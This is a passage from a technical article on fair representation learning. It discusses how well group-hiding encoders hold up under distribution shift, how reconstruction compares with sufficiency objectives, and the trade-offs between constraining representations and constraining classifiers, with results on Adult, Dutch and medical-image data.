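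Parikh and colleagues trained encoders on data with equal base rates and tested them after removing up to three-quarters of the positive cases from one group. The encoder that hid the group lost its parity guarantee, and its parity gap rose from 0.02 to 0.19. The class-conditional encoder's parity gap rose further, from 0.01 to 0.32, although its equalized-odds gap stayed low, at 0.05 before and 0.03 after.

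Shen and colleagues describe an impossibility result for arbitrary shifts in the data distribution. Even if a representation was fair before the shift, prediction rules that use it can have large gaps in both demographic parity and equalized odds afterward. No threshold chosen at training time protects against every possible shift, so the user has to decide which shifts are plausible.

### Is reconstruction the right stand-in for usefulness?

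The reconstruction loss rewards a decoder for rebuilding everything, including details that no later user needs. Because squared error favours high-variance columns, a small encoder may keep a column unrelated to repayment and drop a low-variance column that determines it. The parity constraint does not cause this failure.

In *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning*, Zhou, Ip and Huang (2025) argue that variational autoencoders put reconstruction ahead of fairness and prediction, and that training a decoder on complex data takes a lot of computation. Their objective has no decoder. It rewards dependence between Z and a known label Y, penalises dependence between Z and S, and keeps Z close to a standard normal distribution. The aim is for Z to be sufficient, which means that X provides no further information about Y once Z is known. They prove that if Y is independent of S, an encoder can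 be both sufficient and fair, whatever the weights in the objective.

A linear example illustrates the conflict in other cases. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent standard normal features, S depends only on X₁, and Y depends on X₁ + X₂. The best fair linear encoder keeps X₂, which accounts for half of the variance of X₁ + X₂. The other half comes from X₁, which also carries the information about S, and the user's weights determine how much of that half Z retains. These weights have no fixed relation to ε, and the encoder may be useless for tasks other than predicting Y.

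The evidence on whether labels help is mixed. Luo and colleagues suggest that a label helped FRG so little because a more predictive encoder may also expose more about S. Training may then reject the encoder because it is close to violating the constraint, or it may fail the final test. So a label may help less under a tight threshold than with no threshold.

Luo and colleagues also tested transfer to a new task, predicting patients' age. They trained some encoders with the label for a score of patients' other illnesses, then trained new models to predict age from every encoder's output. Most of the encoders trained with the label had the lowest AUROCs, while FRG and two other label-free methods did better. However, the methods also differed in other ways. One that did badly gives people a small number of discrete codes, which limits what Z can hold for any task. Two of the label-free methods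 exceeded ε more often on the new task than on the original one, so training without labels did not reliably keep the gap down either.

Shen and colleagues trained encoders on Adult with a reconstruction loss and a penalty on the maximum mean discrepancy between the sexes, but no income label:

| Encoder | Balanced accuracy for sex | Balanced accuracy for income | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
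| With the penalty, kernel length 2 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| With the penalty, kernel length 2.8 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.03 |

Training with the reconstruction loss alone preserved much of the information needed to predict income. Adding the penalty removed a large part of that information, but sex could still be predicted with an accuracy of 0.57, which implies a Δ* of at least 0.15.

A low reconstruction loss can be misleading when the decoder receives S. With the normalizing flows in the 2026 study, such a decoder could rebuild every record exactly, yet the AUROC on the Dutch data fell from 0.90 to 0.71 for users who had only Z. A data holder can detect this by training a few label predictors on Z without S, for whatever labels are available, and comparing them with predictors trained on X.

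### Arguments for and against hiding the group

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, argue that hiding the group cannot improve accuracy on data like the training data. They call a fair representation effective if it removes group information that ordinary training would have kept, and harmless if it retains everything in X that helps to predict the label on the test data. Their argument divides the features into those that the condition itself causes, such as the appearance of a skin lesion, and those that group membership causes, such as skin pigmentation:

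1. Ordinary training keeps only features that help to predict the label. Effectiveness therefore requires that group features help to predict the label in the training data, beyond what the condition's own features reveal.
2. A fair representation can use only the condition's own features. Harmlessness therefore requires that group features add nothing in the test data.
3. If the training and test data have the same distribution, the two requirements contradict each other.

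The first step assumes an ideal learner with unlimited data. Real classifiers often keep group information that they don't need. In the X-ray study, separate models recovered sex from an ordinary classifier's representation with an AUROC of 0.98, and hiding most of this information lowered diagnostic accuracy by only 0.01. The proposition also gives no upper bound on the harm.

Jones and colleagues trained 660 models on medical images from five datasets, comparing ordinary training with two ways of removing group information. When the test data matched the training data, adversarial removal never clearly improved accuracy for either group. Accuracy fell most where sex, age or another group attribute was hard to predict from the image, perhaps because the features that indicate the group also indicate the disease. They then added bias to the training data and tested on unbiased data. Removal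 helped the disadvantaged group when the bias had changed how the disease looked in that group and the group was easy to recognise. It helped little when the bias was in the base rates or the labels.

One reply is that accuracy on recorded labels is the wrong standard. Jones and colleagues note that test data from the same source share the bias of the training data, so maximising accuracy on them may reproduce it. Suppose 30 per cent of both groups are truly creditworthy, but assessors overlook a third of the creditworthy people in group 0, so its recorded base rate is 0.20. A rule that correctly classifies everyone has a parity gap of 0. Measured against the records, its error rate is 0.10 in group 0 and 0 in group 1. These rates sum to the minimum that the base-rate bound allows, yet the apparent loss of accuracy from parity is entirely due to the assessors' mistakes.

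The reply works only if someone has reason to think the labels are wrong. If the records in this example are correct, the same rule wrongly approves 10 per cent of group 0, and we can't tell the two cases apart from the arithmetic alone. Equal approval rates also don't show which people the assessors overlooked, which may be why removal did little in the experiments with biased labels. Disease rates can differ between groups for physiological reasons, and Jones and colleagues leave it to domain experts to judge whether a difference is fair.

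Shen and colleagues defend fair representations by showing that a representation that hides the group and predicts the label well limits seven fairness gaps. These include the parity gap, the gaps in T and F, and three measures of how much the relationship between score and outcome differs between the two groups. Both conditions are necessary. Suppose half of each group has a positive outcome, and Z equals the outcome in group 1 and its opposite in group 0. Z is then independent of S, so Δ* is 0, but a rule that approves everyone with Z = 1 approves all the qualified people in group 1 and none in group 0. Over the whole population, this Z does not help predict the outcome.

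Given Δ* and the best balanced accuracy for the label, a linear program returns the largest possible value of each gap. The guarantees are often too weak to use, because a useful one requires a task that Z predicts almost perfectly. For the last encoder in the Adult table above, the guaranteed limit on the gap in T was 1, which any rule meets, while the observed gap was 0.04. On artificial images in which the group was independent of the other attributes, the encoder predicted the background colour with a balanced accuracy of 0.96, and the limit on the gap in T was 0.11, compared with an observed gap of 0.004.

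Shen and colleagues also prove that no representation can meet both conditions perfectly when base rates differ. For Adult's base rates, their inequality caps the balanced accuracy for income at about 0.98 under exact parity. Their encoders lost far more accuracy than this cap requires, so most of the loss came from other causes, such as noisy outcomes, the limits of training and how X relates to both sex and income.

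### When to constrain the classifier instead

If there is only one task and the data holder knows it, the holder can constrain the classifier and leave the representation alone. Hiding the group in Z is enough to give every decision parity, but it isn't necessary for any single decision. Parikh and colleagues compared the two approaches on the Dutch data:

| Method | AUROC | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
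|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Same score distribution in both groups | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Group hidden in Z | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.31 |

More than half of the drop in AUROC came from protecting against rules this user would never apply. Constraining the score did not resolve the conflict with equalized odds, because that conflict depends on the base rates.

A single classifier is also easier to test. Its parity gap is the difference between two approval rates, so the data holder has to allow only for sampling error and doesn't need an auditor that might miss a leak. Knowing the label also lets the holder choose equalized odds where the labels are reliable and parity where they are suspect. The holder can equalize error rates by setting a separate cut-off for each group, but that requires everyone's S at decision time, which Zhao and Gordon note is often unavailable.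 Otherwise the holder can add a penalty during training, which must cover more than the groups' average scores. When Parikh and colleagues matched only those averages within each class, the equalized-odds gap remained between 0.05 and 0.08, no better than without a penalty.

A demographic parity constraint on a single classifier covers only that classifier, so a data holder who later releases the features or the classifier's hidden layers still needs a fair representation.
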